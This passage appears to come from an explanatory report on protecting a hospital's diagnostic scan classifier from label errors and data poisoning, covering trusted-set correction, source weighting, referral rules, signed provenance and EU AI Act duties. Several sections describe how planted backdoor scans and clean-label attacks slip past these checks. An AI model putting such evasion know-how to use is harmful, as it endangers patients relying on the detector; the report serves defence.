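| CIFAR-10, consistent | 53.3 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, consistent | 62.1 | 82.4 | 61.6 | 27.1 |
| Film reviews, random | 27.5 | 45.4 | 26.5 | 24.2 |
| Film reviews, consistent | 50.2 | 45.4 | 50.3 | 24.9 |

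The trusted examples helped most with consistent noise. When more than half of a class has the same wrong label, the recorded labels alone are misleading, but a few trusted examples reveal the error. With random noise on CIFAR-10, Patrini and colleagues' estimate, which needs no trusted data, did just as well.

The film reviews are the closest match to the hospital's data, with two classes and about 390 trusted examples. But these averages include results at noise levels far above the hospital's 5 per cent, so the hospital's gain would probably be much smaller. In a test where a weak classifier produced the wrong labels, so that the errors depended on each image, trusting 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 reduced the error only from 28.3 to 26.9 per cent. On Clothing1M, with all 50,000 checked labels, gold loss correction reached 80.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.0 per cent for forward correction.

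The method assumes that the trusted examples are a fair sample of real cases. If specialists kept only scans on which they all agreed, they would leave out most early lesions, and the estimated miss rate would fall towards 5 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention poisoning as a source of wrong labels, but they did not test an attacker who targets particular examples. Fifty planted scans barely change the average error rates, so estimating the matrix more accurately does not help find them.

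### Sources of unknown reliability

A trusted set can also help show which outside clinics to rely on. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) compare each source with a small reference set by measuring its discrepancy, d. This is the largest difference, for any model in the class, between the error rates on the source and on the reference set. If a clinic had swapped all its labels, a perfect detector would have an error rate of 0 per cent on the reference set and 100 per cent on the clinic's data, so d would be 1.

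To find d, they swap the labels of one of the two datasets and train a classifier on both together. A model that fits this mixture well does well on one dataset and badly on the other. They then choose weights w, which add up to 1, to minimise

(sum of w × d) + λ√(sum of w²/m),

where m is the number of examples from each source. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours using plenty of data. The reference set also serves to choose λ, by cross-validation.

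Suppose two clinics each send 1,000 scans and have discrepancies of 0.02 and 0.30. The second clinic gets no weight if λ is below about 8.9, a tenth of the total weight if λ is 10, and a third if λ is 20.

In one experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert classified reviews of 957 products as positive or negative, using 100 trusted reviews of the product in question and 100 reviews of each of the others. Merging all the reviews gave an error of 31.2 per cent, worse than the 30.1 per cent from the trusted reviews alone. Weighting the sources gave 28.9 per cent.

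They also divided photographs of animals among 59 untrusted sources and a reference set, each with 500 images, and corrupted some of the sources in six ways. With 50 sources corrupted, the method did significantly better than training on the reference set alone in 442 of 510 comparisons and never did significantly worse. When all 59 were corrupted, the two performed equally well. Methods that took a median across sources failed once most sources were corrupted.

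In these tests, every example from a corrupted source was affected. A clinic that hid 50 planted scans among 1,000 honest ones would be much harder to spot, because 50 scans can change a model's error rate at that clinic by at most 4.8 points. With a reference set of 200, an error rate of 10 per cent has a standard error of 2.1 points, and when many models are compared, the largest difference due to chance is bigger still.

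The method can also penalise a good source for being different. If half the scans from a specialist centre show the rare tumour, a detector that misses only that tumour has an error of 50 per cent there and 0.4 per cent on typical cases. The centre's discrepancy is then at least about 0.5, so the method may give the centre little or no weight even though it has the examples the hospital needs most.

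### Asking experts and declining to answer

The hospital could also use active learning, in which the specialists first recheck the scans where the detector's predictions are least certain. If these are the 500 early lesions, checking them takes 25 hours and covers 225 wrong labels. A random sample of 500 scans would contain about 25 wrong labels. The specialists need better evidence than the original readers had, such as a biopsy or a later scan, or they will repeat many of the same mistakes.

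This does little against a backdoor, because a detector that has learned the corner mark classifies the planted scans with high confidence and so does not refer them. An attacker could also plant ambiguous scans to use up the specialists' time. The hospital would still need a random audit, both to give planted scans some chance of reaching a specialist and to estimate error rates, which a sample of difficult scans would exaggerate.

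A detector in use can also refer patients to a doctor when its prediction is uncertain. Suppose it gives a result only when its estimated probability of disease is below 10 or above 90 per cent. It would then refer patients with early lesions, for whom its estimate is about 55 per cent. This limits the harm from labelling mistakes, provided the referral leads to a better test than another reading of the same scan.

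A backdoor can get past this rule with enough training. After four passes through the archive, the simplified detector described earlier assigns only about a 7 per cent chance of disease to a scan that carries the mark but otherwise indicates disease. It would therefore answer "healthy" without referring the patient.

Declining to predict works better against manipulation when it depends on a certificate instead of the model's confidence. With partition voting, the hospital could refer to doctors any patient whose result 50 planted scans might have changed. An attacker could still plant scans that make many votes close, which would flood the doctors with referrals.

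### Signed sources and fixed versions

Provenance records show where each example came from, who labelled it and what has changed since. The main official guidance is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that

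- the original data carry a digital signature, and anyone who changes the data sign the new version,
- a signed database record every change without overwriting earlier entries,
- developers check that database before each training run, and stop and investigate if the check fails,
- publishers of web datasets attach a hash to each item, a short code that changes if the item does, and users discard any item that no longer matches.

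Hashes block the attack that Carlini and colleagues described, in which an attacker buys expired web addresses to poison datasets. According to the NSA, buying enough addresses to poison some datasets effectively could cost as little as $60. For text that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, the NSA suggests taking copies in a random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. It acknowledges that subtle edits can look valid to reviewers and still affect a model.

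For ordinary web pages, which have no trusted original, the NSA suggests accepting an item only if many sites agree on it. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. But the rule could discard correct information about obscure drugs, which few sites mention.

A planted scan that arrives through the normal intake also gets a valid signature, but records make it much easier to respond once one is found. If the audit finds a planted scan and the records trace it to a clinic that sent 500 scans, specialists can recheck that clinic's scans in 25 hours instead of spending 500 hours on the whole archive. The hospital can then return to an unaltered version of the archive saved before the clinic joined and retrain the model on it. The records can also show that one reader or machine accounts for an unusually large share of mistakes.

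Some of the NSA's other advice is weaker against backdoors. If there are few poisoned examples, the NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. This reduces general damage but, judging by Souly and colleagues' later results, does little against a backdoor. The NSA also advises that a sudden change in performance is more likely to indicate an attack than a gradual one, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

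### Attacks on the trusted set

An attacker who can alter the trusted set needs far fewer changes than one who can alter only the main archive. Suppose a dishonest specialist marks five healthy scans in the audit as diseased. Gold loss correction would then average over 45 scans marked diseased instead of 40, and the estimated miss rate would rise from 15 to 24 per cent. The corrected model would classify a group as diseased when only 39 per cent of its recorded labels were "diseased". Five more wrong labels in the main archive would have almost no effect on average error rates.

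A planted scan whose label looks correct (a clean-label attack) can enter the trusted set without an accomplice, because specialists would confirm the label. Gold loss correction then trains on it, as on all trusted examples, without correcting the loss. In the Clothing1M experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues also repeated trusted examples to give them more weight. Doing the same with scans would increase a planted scan's influence.

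Knowing the trusted set also helps an attacker. When privacy rules prevent sources from sharing their data, Konstantinov and Lampert suggest sending them the trusted set so that each can calculate its own discrepancy. They propose secure hardware to prevent a hostile clinic from falsifying the result. However, the clinic could also design its planted scans to look normal beside the trusted set, and secure hardware would not stop that.

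The hospital can reduce these risks by fixing which version of the archive it will use before it draws the sample, so that nobody can choose which scans enter. It can have two specialists label the scans independently, using biopsy results. It can then sign the finished set and keep it away from the people who supply training data. It also has to replace the set from time to time. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a new X-ray machine can change how images look. A set collected on the old machine would then make legitimate new scans seem suspect.

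### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act deals with errors and manipulation in separate articles. Article 10, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers the data behind high-risk systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Developers must also have suitable procedures for matters such as data origin, labelling and cleaning. The article sets no maximum error rate, so developers can't tell from it whether 500 mistakes in 10,000 scans would be acceptable.

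The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the rules that cover poisoning. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour, and developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in operation, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Such a plan could include referring patients to a doctor when the detector is uncertain. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs become its future training data. This could happen if the hospital added the detector's diagnoses to the archive.

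These duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Another firm's summary, COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, places medical devices in the second group, so the later date would apply to a high-risk detector sold as part of a medical device. COBALT attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and official guidelines.

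CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the NSA guidance, but the guidance is not legally binding.
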